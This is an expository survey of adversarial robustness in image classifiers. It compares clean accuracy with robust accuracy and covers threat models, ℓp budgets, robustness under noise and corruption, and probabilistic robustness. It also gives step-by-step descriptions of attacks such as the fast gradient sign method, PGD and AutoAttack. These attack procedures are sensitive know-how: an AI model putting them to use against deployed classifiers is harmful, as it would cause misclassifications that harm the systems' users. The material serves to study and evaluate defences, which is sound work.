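# Average-case and worst-case performance of neural networks under adversarial attack, and what the gap means for benchmark scores

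## Average accuracy, adversarial examples and the two quantities compared

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, which a training procedure tunes on example data. People mostly judge a network by its average-case performance, which is how often it is right on inputs drawn at random from a stated distribution, such as photographs that people post online. Its worst-case performance is how often it stays right when an opponent may change each input in the most harmful way that stated rules allow. The two can differ greatly. Researchers have known since 2013 that a network can label nearly every image in a standard test correctly and still mislabel nearly all of them after changes that a person can hardly see. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) begin *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* with the question of whether improving average-case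 performance also improves worst-case performance. The answer matters to anyone who reads a high test score as a sign that a system is reliable.

### What a test score estimates

A classifier takes an input x, such as an image stored as a list of pixel brightnesses, and returns one label from a fixed set, such as "cat" or "truck". To build one, developers collect labelled examples and split them into a training set, which they use to tune the network, and a test set, which they hold back until the end. Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* calls this split the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends. The split matters because a large network can memorise its training images, so its accuracy on them would be a poor guide to its accuracy on new ones. The share of unaltered test images that the network labels correctly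 is its clean accuracy, the usual benchmark score.

That score estimates a quantity nobody can observe directly. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) defines this quantity as an expected error over a distribution D of labelled images, which is the probability that the classifier f gives the wrong label for a fresh image from D. The average error on the test set, a finite number of draws from D, is used as the estimate.

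A test score estimates average accuracy more precisely when the test set is larger. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a score s on n right-or-wrong questions as √(s(1 − s)/n), and a 95% interval as the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For a classifier that labels 95% of 10,000 random images correctly, the standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 10,000), or about 0.22 percentage points, so the interval is 95% ± 0.43 points. Four times as many images would halve the interval's width. The formula assumes that the questions are drawn independently, which is often not true of test sets. On a reading test in which many questions share one passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent.

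Even a correct confidence interval accounts only for chance in which images were drawn. It applies to other images picked from the same source in the same way, not to images that reach the classifier by any other route. Recht and colleagues showed that a small departure from those conditions is enough to make the interval no longer apply. They built a new test set for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, using the original source and labelling instructions. One widely used network had scored 95.9% on the old test set, with an interval from 95.5% to 96.3%. It scored 89.7% on the 2,000 new images, although nobody had tried to fool it. Their analysis suggests the most likely cause is that the new images were slightly harder. The ranking of the networks hardly changed, so the old scores were still a good guide to which network was better, but a poor guide to how often any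 of them would be wrong.

Random testing also seldom finds rare failures. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, consider a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure, so the tester would almost certainly conclude that the system never fails. Those odds don't apply to an attacker who deliberately searches for the failure.

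### The discovery of adversarial examples

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues took an image x, chose a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change r that made the network give x + r that label while keeping all pixel values within the legal range. They succeeded on every image they tried, usually with changes too faint to notice, and named the altered images adversarial examples.

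One of their small networks read handwritten digits with 1.54% error on the test set and none on the training set. Deliberately chosen changes with an average size of 0.065 per pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, raised its error on the training images to 100%. Larger random noise, of size 0.1, caused no errors, and noise of size 0.3 caused 4.3% error. The direction of the chosen changes therefore explains the failure, not their size. Images altered to fool one of their digit classifiers also fooled others, at rates between 2% and 87% depending on the pair.

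*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains adversarial examples with simple arithmetic. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of n pixels by a weight, adds up the products and decides by whether the total is high or low. An attacker who can change each pixel by at most ε does the most harm by changing every pixel by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, so that all the changes shift the total in the same direction. If the weights have average magnitude m, the total shifts by εmn. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, and typically shift the total by only about εm√n if the weights have similar magnitudes. The attacker's change therefore has about √n times the effect of an equally faint random one. This ratio grows with the number of pixels, and is about 28 for a digit image with 784 pixels.

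"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tested the fast gradient sign method on a linear classifier that told 3s from 7s with 1.6% error. With ε, the limit on the change to each pixel, set to 0.25, the error rose to 99%. Changes of this size are visible, but people can still read the digits easily. For a linear classifier, the method also finds the true worst case within this limit, which is seldom available for deep networks.

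Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that classifiers with excellent test scores had built a "Potemkin village" that works on natural data but fails elsewhere. That goes somewhat beyond what they measured, and they qualify it in the same paper. A deep network, unlike a linear one, can at least represent a function that resists small changes, but ordinary training does not require it to learn one. Linearity may also not fully explain adversarial examples. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) cites several later attempts to explain them.

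### Stating the rules of an attack

A claim about a classifier's worst-case performance needs a threat model, which is a set of assumptions about the attacker. Without one, the claim that a system is robust is either impossible to refute or trivially false, because any classifier will fail against an attacker who can do anything. Carlini and colleagues divide the threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and NIST (2025), the US standards agency, organizes its official taxonomy of attacks similarly.

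An attacker may want the network to give any wrong label, or one particular wrong label. Someone attacking a malware detector wants it to label a malicious file as harmless, and gains little from having a harmless file labeled as malicious.

Most of the mathematics in a threat model describes the attacker's capabilities. *Curriculum Adversarial Training* (Cai, Du and colleagues, 2018) gives the usual formal definition, in which x* is an adversarial example for an image x with true label y if f(x*) ≠ y and d(x, x*) ≤ ε. Here f is the classifier and d measures the distance between the two images. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change that the threat model allows, and it has to be small enough that the true label stays the same. Some researchers also require that the classifier labels x correctly.

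For images, d is normally a norm of the change, which turns a list of pixel changes into a single size. Four norms are common. The ℓ0 norm counts the pixels that changed, ℓ1 adds up the sizes of the changes, ℓ2 is the Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of squares), and ℓ∞ is the largest single change. Suppose an attacker alters 16 pixels by 2 brightness steps each. The change measures 16 in ℓ0, 32 in ℓ1, 8 in ℓ2 and 2 in ℓ∞. If the attacker instead alters one pixel by 8 steps, the change measures 8 in both ℓ2 and ℓ∞. Any ℓ2 budget therefore allows both attacks or neither, while an ℓ∞ budget of 4 allows only the first.

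What a robustness score means therefore depends on the norm and budget. The public leaderboard RobustBench ranks CIFAR-10 classifiers under two budgets: 8/255 in ℓ∞, which lets every colour value change by up to 8 of its 255 steps, and 0.5 in ℓ2. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and changing all of them by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74, well over the 0.5 limit. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which took 186 robustly trained models from RobustBench, accordingly treats the ℓ2 setting as the weaker threat. Still, neither budget contains the other. A change of 0.5 to a single colour value is within the ℓ2 limit but about sixteen times the ℓ∞ limit.

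Carlini and colleagues concede that real attackers do not limit themselves to small ℓp changes. They still defend testing against such changes, arguing that a model that resists them may fail under realistic conditions, but one that does not resist them almost certainly will. The first claim is hard to dispute, but the second is a judgement, and it is more convincing for an attacker who can search freely than for one who gets a few blind attempts.

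In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model completely, including its weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this knowledge and can at most send inputs and see the outputs. Grey-box attacks fall in between. According to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), white-box attacks have become the usual test because they are the strongest and so measure robustness most accurately. A model that withstands every white-box attack within a budget also withstands every black-box attack within it, but not vice versa. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns that attack success rates are meaningful only under a defined threat model and that readers cannot compare them directly across different threat models.

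### Average risk and adversarial risk

With the rules fixed, the two quantities take almost the same form. Let loss(f(x), y) measure how wrong the classifier's answer is, and let E stand for the average over labelled inputs drawn from D. Then

average risk = E[loss(f(x), y)]

adversarial risk = E[max over allowed δ of loss(f(x + δ), y)]

where δ is a change within the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the second expression the thing to minimise in training, and it has been the standard way to state the problem since. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, average risk is the error rate that clean accuracy estimates. Adversarial risk is then the error rate when every input receives its most harmful allowed change, and one minus that is the robust accuracy. No change at all is always among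 the allowed changes, so adversarial risk can never be lower than average risk. *Adversarial robustness for latent models* (2021) calls the difference the boundary risk.

Robust accuracy is an average over test images, with each image scored under the worst change the attacker is allowed to make to it. If a classifier is tested on 1,000 images, it might classify 700 correctly whatever the attacker does within the budget, 250 correctly until the attacker makes the best allowed change, and 50 incorrectly even without an attack. Its clean accuracy would be 95% and its robust accuracy 70%. The worst case over all inputs would be the highest loss on any single input, and by that measure the classifier fails even without an attacker, because it already misclassifies 50 images.

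Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, compare three quantities: expected risk, adversarial risk, and worst-case risk, which is the maximum over every input the distribution can produce. Adversarial risk is a local proxy for worst-case risk and a lower bound on it. When labels are simply right or wrong, worst-case risk is nearly useless, because almost every classifier errs on some input. It becomes informative when errors vary in size. Nugent and Deng (2026), in *Procedural Adversarial Learning*, search for the worst case with programs that generate scenes from a few dozen settings, such as lighting, layout and pose. The worst case is then the largest error over all combinations of settings, rather than an average of local maxima around existing photographs. They did this because vision networks with a low average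 error still fail on seemingly simple scenes.

The average risk is also easier to estimate than the worst-case risk. A few hundred or a few thousand random draws give a decent estimate of the average. The inner maximum in the worst-case risk is usually too hard to compute exactly, so published robust accuracy is measured against particular attacks, and a better attack can only lower it.

### Two differences that share a name

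Researchers use the word "gap" for two subtractions that measure different things. The robustness gap is a single model's clean accuracy minus its robust accuracy. For the classifier above, it is 95 − 70 = 25 points.

The accuracy loss from robustness is the difference in accuracy between two models on unaltered images. Suppose the same team trains a second classifier on attacked images so that it learns to resist them, a method called adversarial training. If the new classifier scores 90% clean and 80% robust, its own robustness gap is 10 points. The accuracy loss is 95 − 90 = 5 points, which users who face no attacker would give up by switching to the new classifier.

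A small robustness gap does not by itself make a classifier good. A classifier that answers "cat" to every image has a gap of zero, since no attack can change its answer, but it is right only 10% of the time on a balanced ten-class test. The gap can also change independently of the clean accuracy lost to robust training. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) reports results for a ResNet-50 network trained in two ways on ImageNet100, a benchmark of photographs in 100 classes. The ordinary version had 79.00% clean accuracy and 45.92% robust accuracy, a gap of about 33 points. The version trained to resist changes within a small budget of 0.25 had 79.28% clean and 73.60% robust accuracy, a gap of under 6 points, and its clean accuracy was slightly higher than the ordinary version's.

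Accuracy falls further under larger perturbation budgets. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's ℓ∞ comparison has 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy, a robustness gap of about 18 points. Its clean accuracy is 5.9 points below that of the best ordinary model of any design. Unlike the robustness gap, this difference depends on the choice of reference model, and it would usually be smaller against an ordinary model of the same design.

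## Measures of robustness between the average and the worst case

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified images that a network classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under the most harmful change within the budget. Several measures lie between the two, and they differ in how much weight they give to the harmful changes among all those allowed. The choice of measure matters because harmful changes can be extremely rare and still be easy for an attacker to find.

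A linear classifier of the kind Goodfellow and colleagues analysed shows how rare adversarial perturbations can be. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour channels has 150,528 input values. Suppose the classifier answers "cat" if its score, the weighted sum of these values, is above zero. Let the weights be equal in size, some positive and some negative, with squares that sum to 1, so that each has size 1/√150,528, or about 0.0026. The attacker may change each input value by at most ε = 4/255, or about 0.0157 on a scale from 0 to 1.

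The most harmful change lowers the score by ε√150,528, or about 6.1. A change of the same size with random signs typically moves it by ε, or about 0.016. The ratio is again the square root of the number of input values (the dimension), here about 388.

On an image with a score of 0.1, the classifier is almost perfectly robust to random changes but not robust at all to an attacker who knows the weights. A random change flips the label only if it lands more than six standard deviations from its average, which happens about once in ten billion draws. The attacker can flip the label with less than 2% of the budget.

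### Random noise and natural corruptions

Let δ be a random change to an image x, drawn from a stated distribution such as independent Gaussian noise on each input value, and let p(x) be the probability that the classifier mislabels x + δ. Then p(x) is the failure probability in the neighbourhood of x, and 1 − p(x) is the image's probabilistic robustness. The average of p(x) over the test distribution is the classifier's error under random noise.

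That average doesn't show how the failures are spread across images. Suppose two classifiers have a noise error of 1%. One fails on each image in 1% of noise draws, while the other always fails on 1% of images and never on the rest. A camera that takes several frames of the same scene, each with fresh noise, could correct most of the first classifier's errors by majority vote, but none of the second's.

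When p(x) is very small, plain sampling is too slow to measure it. For the linear example, a tester would need about ten billion draws to expect a single failure. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) instead uses multi-level splitting, an older technique for rare events. The method sets a series of thresholds that lead from ordinary outcomes to failure, estimates the probability of reaching each threshold from the one before, and multiplies the results. Samples that reach one threshold serve as starting points for the next. If one sample in ten passes each threshold, ten thresholds are enough to estimate a probability of one in ten billion.

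Blur, fog, poor contrast and compression also degrade real images. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, define corruption robustness as the probability that a classifier correctly labels an image drawn at random from a stated distribution of corrupted images. The error under natural corruptions is one minus this probability. They use Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich's benchmark of 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity.

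A single average over such a benchmark can be misleading. On the CIFAR-10 version, an ordinary network averaged 76.3% accuracy and an adversarially trained one 80.9%. Under the most severe loss of contrast, however, the ordinary network scored 85.7% and the adversarially trained one 55.3%. A third network, trained on images with mild Gaussian noise, had the best average, 81.2%, but scored 19.4% under the same loss of contrast.

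The result can also depend on incidental details, such as how the test images are stored. Ford and colleagues trained a network with Gaussian noise on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Under the most severe Gaussian noise, it labelled 57% of images correctly when they added the noise in the computer's memory, but only 10% on the benchmark's published files, which JPEG compression had altered slightly.

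### From mean loss to maximum loss

Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, join noise and attack on a single scale. For each image they compute

(E[loss(f(x + δ), y)^q])^(1/q)

where E is the average over random changes δ, and then average the result over images. This is the q-norm of the loss. It is unrelated to the ℓp norms that limit the size of a change. At q = 1 the formula gives the mean loss under random changes. As q grows, the largest losses dominate the average, and in the limit the formula gives the maximum loss, which is the adversarial one.

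Suppose the loss around an image is 0.1 everywhere except in a region that contains a millionth of the allowed changes, where it is 10. The measure is about 0.1 at q = 1, 2.5 at q = 10 and 8.7 at q = 100, and it approaches 10 as q grows. A tester who draws 500 random changes has a 0.05% chance of landing in the region, so they would almost always report 0.1 for every q.

Rice and colleagues therefore use path sampling. Their sampler starts with ordinary random changes and gradually shifts towards those with higher loss, using the gradient where one exists. The geometric mean of the losses along this path estimates the q-norm. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network at q = 1,000, plain sampling gave 1.216 and path sampling gave 4.991. Plain sampling underestimates the norm because it misses high losses, so the higher figure is the better estimate.

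The table gives their path-sampling estimates for three CIFAR-10 networks when each colour value can change by up to 0.03. The last column gives the loss under projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes repeated small steps to raise the loss while staying within that limit.

| Training | q = 1 | q = 10 | q = 100 | q = 1,000 | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.453 | 0.841 | 2.718 | 4.991 | 18.142 |
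| With random noise | 0.405 | 0.546 | 1.490 | 3.140 | 14.240 |
| Adversarial | 0.733 | 0.734 | 0.743 | 0.796 | 1.411 |

The adversarially trained network is the worst of the three at q = 1, overtakes the ordinary network before q = 10, and is the best from q = 100 onwards. Someone who wants some protection against bad luck, but has no attacker in mind, might therefore prefer it to the ordinary network even at q = 10.

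Even at q = 1,000, the ordinary network's loss is far below its loss under attack. The gap is much smaller when the allowed changes have few dimensions, because random sampling has fewer directions to search and comes much closer to the worst case. Rice and colleagues also tested small rotations, rescalings, crops and flips, which take only a handful of numbers to describe. For these changes, the ordinary network's loss was 4.889 at q = 1,000, against 5.625 for the worst change they found.

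The weakness of this scale is that q has no everyday meaning, so nobody can say what value a hospital or a car maker should require.

### Tolerating a small share of failures

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, make that objection to the q-norm and propose a more interpretable parameter, a tolerance ρ. They count an image as robust if p(x) ≤ ρ, meaning that at most a share ρ of random changes cause an error. ProbAcc(ρ) is the share of test images that pass. With ρ = 0.01, an image passes if the classifier labels at least 99% of its randomly changed versions correctly.

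For losses that vary in size, the corresponding quantity is the ρ-essential supremum, the smallest number that the loss exceeds with probability at most ρ. At ρ = 0 it is the maximum loss, ignoring sets of changes that have probability zero. This quantity is difficult to minimise directly, so Robey and colleagues minimise an upper bound on it in training. The bound is the average loss over the worst share ρ of changes, known in finance as conditional value at risk.

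In high dimensions, even a very small ρ is far from the worst case. Robey and colleagues prove this for two classes of Gaussian data in d dimensions, with changes drawn uniformly from a ball of radius ε. The best linear classifier with tolerance ρ is also the best one against an attacker limited to a radius smaller than ε. That radius is the distance from the centre of the ball to a flat cut that leaves a share ρ of its volume on the far side.

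Most of a high-dimensional ball lies close to any flat cut through its centre, so this distance is small. For ρ = 0.01 it is about 2.33ε/√d, which with 150,528 dimensions is 0.6% of the attacker's real radius. Even a tolerance of one in a billion raises it only to about 1.5%. For any fixed ρ above zero, the extra error from requiring robustness shrinks towards zero as the dimension grows, while at ρ = 0 it does not. Robey and colleagues present this as an advantage, because a designer can protect against almost all changes while losing almost no accuracy. However, the few changes left unprotected include nearly all those an attacker would use.

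Their CIFAR-10 results show the same split. With changes of up to 8/255 per colour value, their method reached 93.82% clean accuracy and a ProbAcc(0.01) of 88.55%, but only 0.71% accuracy under a PGD attack. Adversarial training with PGD reached 84.38% clean accuracy, a ProbAcc(0.01) of 82.32% and 47.07% accuracy under the attack.

Whether Robey and colleagues' method or PGD training resists noise better depends on which images are counted. In *PRBench*, a comparison of 229 trained models, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) object that Robey and colleagues include images that the classifier gets wrong even without noise. They count only images that it gets right without noise, arguing that consistently giving a wrong answer is not robustness. Dividing each ProbAcc by the clean accuracy roughly approximates this change and reverses the order, with Robey and colleagues' method at about 94% and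 PGD training at about 98%. Both ways of counting are valid. Counting only the initially correct images isolates the effect of the noise, while counting all images measures how often a user can expect a reliable answer.

### From errors in noise to errors nearby

Scores under random noise and under adversarial changes are very different but related. For a linear classifier, each determines the other. Let σ be the standard deviation of Gaussian noise on each input value, and μ the share of noisy copies of an image that the classifier mislabels. The Euclidean distance from the clean image to the nearest error is then −σΦ⁻¹(μ), where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For μ = 0.01, the distance is 2.33σ.

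Ford and colleagues calculate this for CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 values. If a model misclassifies 1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.1, the nearest error is 0.23 from the original image, more than 20 times closer than a typical noisy copy, which is 5.54 away.

Ford and colleagues apply the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality to classifiers of any other shape. Let E be the set of inputs that the classifier gets wrong, and let μ be the share of noisy copies that fall in E. The share within distance t of E is then at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + t/σ). Setting this bound to one half gives t = −σΦ⁻¹(μ), the same expression as before. The bound holds because, of all sets with a given probability, a half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary) gains the least probability when it expands by a given distance. With any other shape, errors are therefore at least as close to the typical noisy copy.

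If a classifier mislabels 1% of the copies of an image with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to each value, at least half of those copies lie within 2.33σ of an error. By comparison, the noise has a length of about 388σ in an image with 150,528 values. A different architecture or training method can avoid this only by reducing the number of errors in noise.

However, the theorem applies to the noisy copies, not to the clean image. Suppose a classifier errs only on inputs beyond a certain distance from the clean image, and 1% of noisy copies fall beyond that cutoff. In high dimensions the length of the noise hardly varies, so the cutoff is at about 390σ and the typical noisy copy is less than 2σ from it. The inequality holds even though the clean image is about 390σ from the nearest error.

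Ford and colleagues measured how errors in noise relate to the distance to the nearest error in real networks. For each test image, they found the noise level that caused 1% error, then used PGD to search for the error closest to the clean image. For most images in ordinary CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, the noise level and the distance to the error PGD found were related roughly as a flat boundary would predict. An adversarially trained network departed most from the prediction, with errors farther away than expected. They concluded that adversarial examples so close to an image are unsurprising, given how often networks fail in noise. The evidence supports this for the typical image, though the nearest error may be closer than the one PGD found.

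Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, prove a related result for n-bit inputs, assuming that every input is equally likely and measuring distance by the number of flipped bits. For any classifier that is wrong on 1% of inputs, an attacker can raise the error to 50% by flipping up to about 1.17√n bits, or about 117 bits when n is 10,000. The constant 1.17 is accurate enough for large n, and 1.52 suffices for every n.

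The attacker's task is hardest when the classifier errs only on, for example, strings with unusually many ones. The number of ones has a standard deviation of √n/2, so the top 1% of strings begins 2.33 standard deviations, or about 1.17√n, above the average. The geometry is the same as in the Gaussian case.

The assumptions limit how far the result applies to photographs. Uniformly random bits look like static, and Diochnos and colleagues state that neither their bounds nor the others proved at the time cover image distributions. They also count a changed string as an error only if the classifier's output differs from that string's own true label, which may not match the original's. The usual threat models for images instead assume that a small change does not affect the true label.

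### Sampling around a successful attack

Testing with more noise is a poor way to look for adversarial examples. In *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) looked for a small successful attack on each image, then tried 2,000 random changes up to ten times as large. They could attack 94.2% of ImageNet images on ResNet-50, a widely used network, but the random changes caused errors on only 2.5% of those images. They also prove that, for an image at a fixed distance from a flat boundary, the chance that a random change crosses it falls exponentially as the dimension grows.

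The same experiment also shows where the flat-boundary assumption fails. On two-class problems from CIFAR-10, random changes ten times as long as the attack caused at least one error on about 41% of the attackable test images. If the boundary were flat and the attack had found the nearest point on it, a random change of that length would cross it only as an outlier of more than five standard deviations, which would almost never occur in 2,000 draws. Either the boundaries curve towards the random changes or the attack missed closer errors.

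*How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?* (Rossolini, 2026) compares attacks on ResNet-50 with up to 700,000 random perturbations per image. Even that many samples cannot rule out rare failures, because if none of the 700,000 caused an error, the failure probability could still be as high as about four in a million, at 95% confidence.

Rossolini's main contribution is a measure that moves gradually from noise to attack. It takes the direction v that an attack has found, scaled to length 1, and adds κ times v to Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 in every input value. It then rescales the sum to the size of the budget and records how often the classifier fails. At κ = 0 the changes are pure noise, and as κ grows they converge on the attack. For an input with D values, Rossolini uses κ = D^(1/4) as a reference point, which is just under 20 for an ImageNet image. Up to roughly that point,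 the images that fail most often are largely the same as under pure noise.

With ε = 4/255, a 20-step PGD attack succeeded on every ResNet-50 image. Around the direction of that attack, about 1.5% of perturbations caused an error at the reference κ, and the share reached a quarter only when κ rose to 244. Rossolini concludes that PGD exploits extremely narrow regions and that its success rate alone is a poor measure of robustness to noise.

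The second conclusion follows from the numbers, but the first is less certain. At the reference κ, a perturbation makes an angle of about 87 degrees with the attack direction, so it is "nearby" only in comparison with pure noise. At κ = 244 the angle is still about 58 degrees. In the linear example, a perturbation as long as the attack, but with κ just under 20, would move the score by about 0.3, while the full attack moves it by 6.1. Most images that the attack can flip would still be classified correctly under this perturbation, even though the errors fill an entire half of the input space. Rossolini's rescaling weakens the perturbation further by shrinking the noise until its largest entry equals ε, which leaves most entries much smaller. A failure rate of 1.5% is therefore compatible with very broad regions of error.

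Rossolini's comparison between attacks does not depend on that interpretation. On a CIFAR-10 network with the same ε, PGD succeeded on 99.9% of images and the simpler fast gradient sign method on 65.6%. The order reversed at the reference κ for CIFAR-10, about 7, where 1.8% of perturbations around the PGD direction caused errors, compared with 5.7% around the fast gradient sign direction. A tester who uses attacks to find weaknesses to noise may therefore learn more from the weaker attack.

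### Sensor noise and attackers

For a camera with a noisy sensor and no opponent, the relevant measure is the probability of failure under that sensor's noise, averaged over the images it will see. Worst-case error would count failures that the sensor will almost never produce. The table shows PRBench results for ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 in three ways. The two noise rows give the average probability that a network still labels an image correctly when noise is added, counting only images it labels correctly without noise. The attack is AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks.

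| Measure | Ordinary training | Training with uniform noise | Adversarial training (PGD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 94.85% | 94.17% | 83.83% |
| Still correct, noise up to 0.03 | 97.64% | 99.12% | 99.63% |
| Still correct, noise up to 0.12 | 47.07% | 70.48% | 94.85% |
| Robust accuracy under AutoAttack | 0.0% | 0.0% | 46.34% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude from results like these that adversarial training improves resistance to noise "for free", and that training on noise does not improve resistance to attack. But a camera's user also has to count the images each network gets wrong without noise. Multiplying these results by clean accuracy gives the approximate share of all images that each network gets right in noise. With faint noise, that is about 93% for the ordinary network and 84% for the adversarially trained one, so the ordinary network is the better choice. With the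 stronger noise, the figures are about 45% and 80%. The user therefore needs to know how noisy the sensor is, and can't choose between the networks from a worst-case score alone.

The right measure of robustness depends on what the attacker can do. An attacker who can only submit random changes succeeds on an image within k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p(x))^k, where p(x) is the image's failure probability. In the linear example, that attacker would need about seven billion attempts for an even chance, while an attacker who knows the weights needs a single attempt. Failure probability is therefore a reasonable measure against random attempts but almost useless against an informed attacker, for whom only the worst case within the budget matters. Natural corruptions are also a poor substitute for the worst case, since they cover only the kinds of damage that the benchmark's designers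 thought of.

Noise tests can still expose some false claims of worst-case robustness. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that later attacks had broken, and none had improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. A test that takes minutes would have raised doubts about all of them. However, the same test can also cast doubt on a defence that works. One adversarially trained digit classifier resisted small changes to each pixel, yet it scored 78.2% in Gaussian noise, where an ordinary one scored 96.9%.

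The choice of measure also affects training. In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) train a network on attacked images but give less weight to those with the highest loss, so that it does not concentrate on the most extreme cases. This raised probabilistic robustness in their experiments. It is a sensible trade-off for a designer concerned about noise, but an informed attacker would look for the cases that the method gives less weight.

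## How the worst case is estimated: attacks and certificates

For a large network, nobody can compute the most harmful change within the budget exactly. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that even deciding whether a harmful change exists is NP-complete for common networks, so no known algorithm stays fast as the network grows. Testers therefore bound the worst case from two sides, with attacks and with proofs.

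An attack searches for a change to an image that makes the network label it wrongly. If the attack succeeds, the network is not robust on that image. If it fails, such a change may still exist. The share of test images that the network still labels correctly under attack is therefore an upper bound on its robust accuracy.

A certificate is a proof that no change within the budget alters the network's answer on a given image. The share of images with both a correct label and a certificate is a lower bound, because an image without a certificate may still be robust. So

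certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

The classifier in the earlier example labels 950 of 1,000 test images correctly, and 700 of them whatever the attacker does. A tester doesn't observe the 700, but might find that the classifier still labels 760 images correctly under an attack and that 600 have certificates, and conclude that robust accuracy is between 60% and 76%. A robustness gap measured with an attack can't exceed the true gap. Here the measured gap would be 95 − 76 = 19 points, and the true gap is 25.

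Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) explain in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that the designers of a defence would have to show that no attack can succeed, because one successful attack is enough to refute it.

### Projected gradient descent

Most attacks use the gradient of the loss, a list of slopes that shows how the loss would change if each input value rose slightly. The fast gradient sign method uses these slopes once, to move every value by the full ε in the harmful direction. In a deep network the slopes change along the way, so a single long step can miss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps instead and recomputes the gradient after each one. For an ℓ∞ budget it works as follows:

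1. Random start: add a random amount between −ε and ε to each input value.
2. Gradient step: compute the gradient at the current image, and move every value up or down by a small step α, whichever raises the loss.
3. Projection: move any value that is now more than ε from the original back to the nearest allowed value, and keep all values within the legal brightness range.
4. Repeat the gradient step and the projection a fixed number of times.

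Mądry and colleagues write the update as

x_(t+1) = Π(x_t + α · sign(∇L(x_t, y)))

where x_t is the image after t steps, y the true label, ∇L the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and Π the projection. The attack climbs the loss, and the word "descent" comes from treating it as descent on the negative of the loss.

If a pixel has brightness 100, ε is 8 brightness levels and α is 2, the random start might move the pixel to 105. If the gradient stays positive, the first step takes it to 107 and the second to 109, which the projection resets to 108. For an ℓ2 budget, each step follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and the projection shrinks any total change longer than ε to length ε.

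PGD can still get stuck on a low peak. To see how often this happens, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starts around each of several test images. The end points lay far apart, but their losses were nearly equal, without outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find much higher losses, but conceded that isolated higher peaks could exist. PGD's estimate for their own CIFAR-10 network was fairly accurate: a stronger set of attacks later lowered the measured robust accuracy from 47.04% to 44.04%. For many other networks, PGD overestimated robust accuracy by tens of percentage points.

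### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, trace some of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and others to the usual loss, cross-entropy. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the true label. When that probability is almost exactly 1, the gradient is so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a network's class scores by a large constant can produce this effect without changing any of its predictions.

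A network's measured accuracy can depend heavily on which attack is used. One CIFAR-10 network with 81.30% clean accuracy kept 79.67% under a PGD attack on cross-entropy, but only 40.22% under Croce and Hein's full set of attacks. They found that dividing the class scores by a constant was enough to make such a PGD attack far more effective.

That set is AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with settings fixed in advance:

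- APGD-CE is PGD on cross-entropy with an automatic step size. The step starts at 2ε and halves whenever progress stalls.
- APGD-DLR runs the same search on a different loss, which compares the score of the true class with that of a wrong one and divides by a difference between the top scores. Rescaling the scores has no effect on this ratio. The attack aims in turn at the nine wrong labels with the highest scores.
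- FAB looks for the smallest change that causes an error, instead of the highest loss within the budget.
- Square Attack uses no gradients. It tries random changes, observes the class scores and keeps the changes that help, for up to 5,000 queries.

AutoAttack counts an image as failed if any of its four attacks succeeds, because robust accuracy by definition requires the right answer under every allowed change. Averaging the four results would instead measure performance against an attacker who picks one attack at random and never tries another.

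The attacks also do not all succeed on the same images. Run separately against one CIFAR-10 network, the four attacks reduced its accuracy to 56.64%, 35.93%, 35.41% and 61.30%. Together they reduced it to 34.22%.

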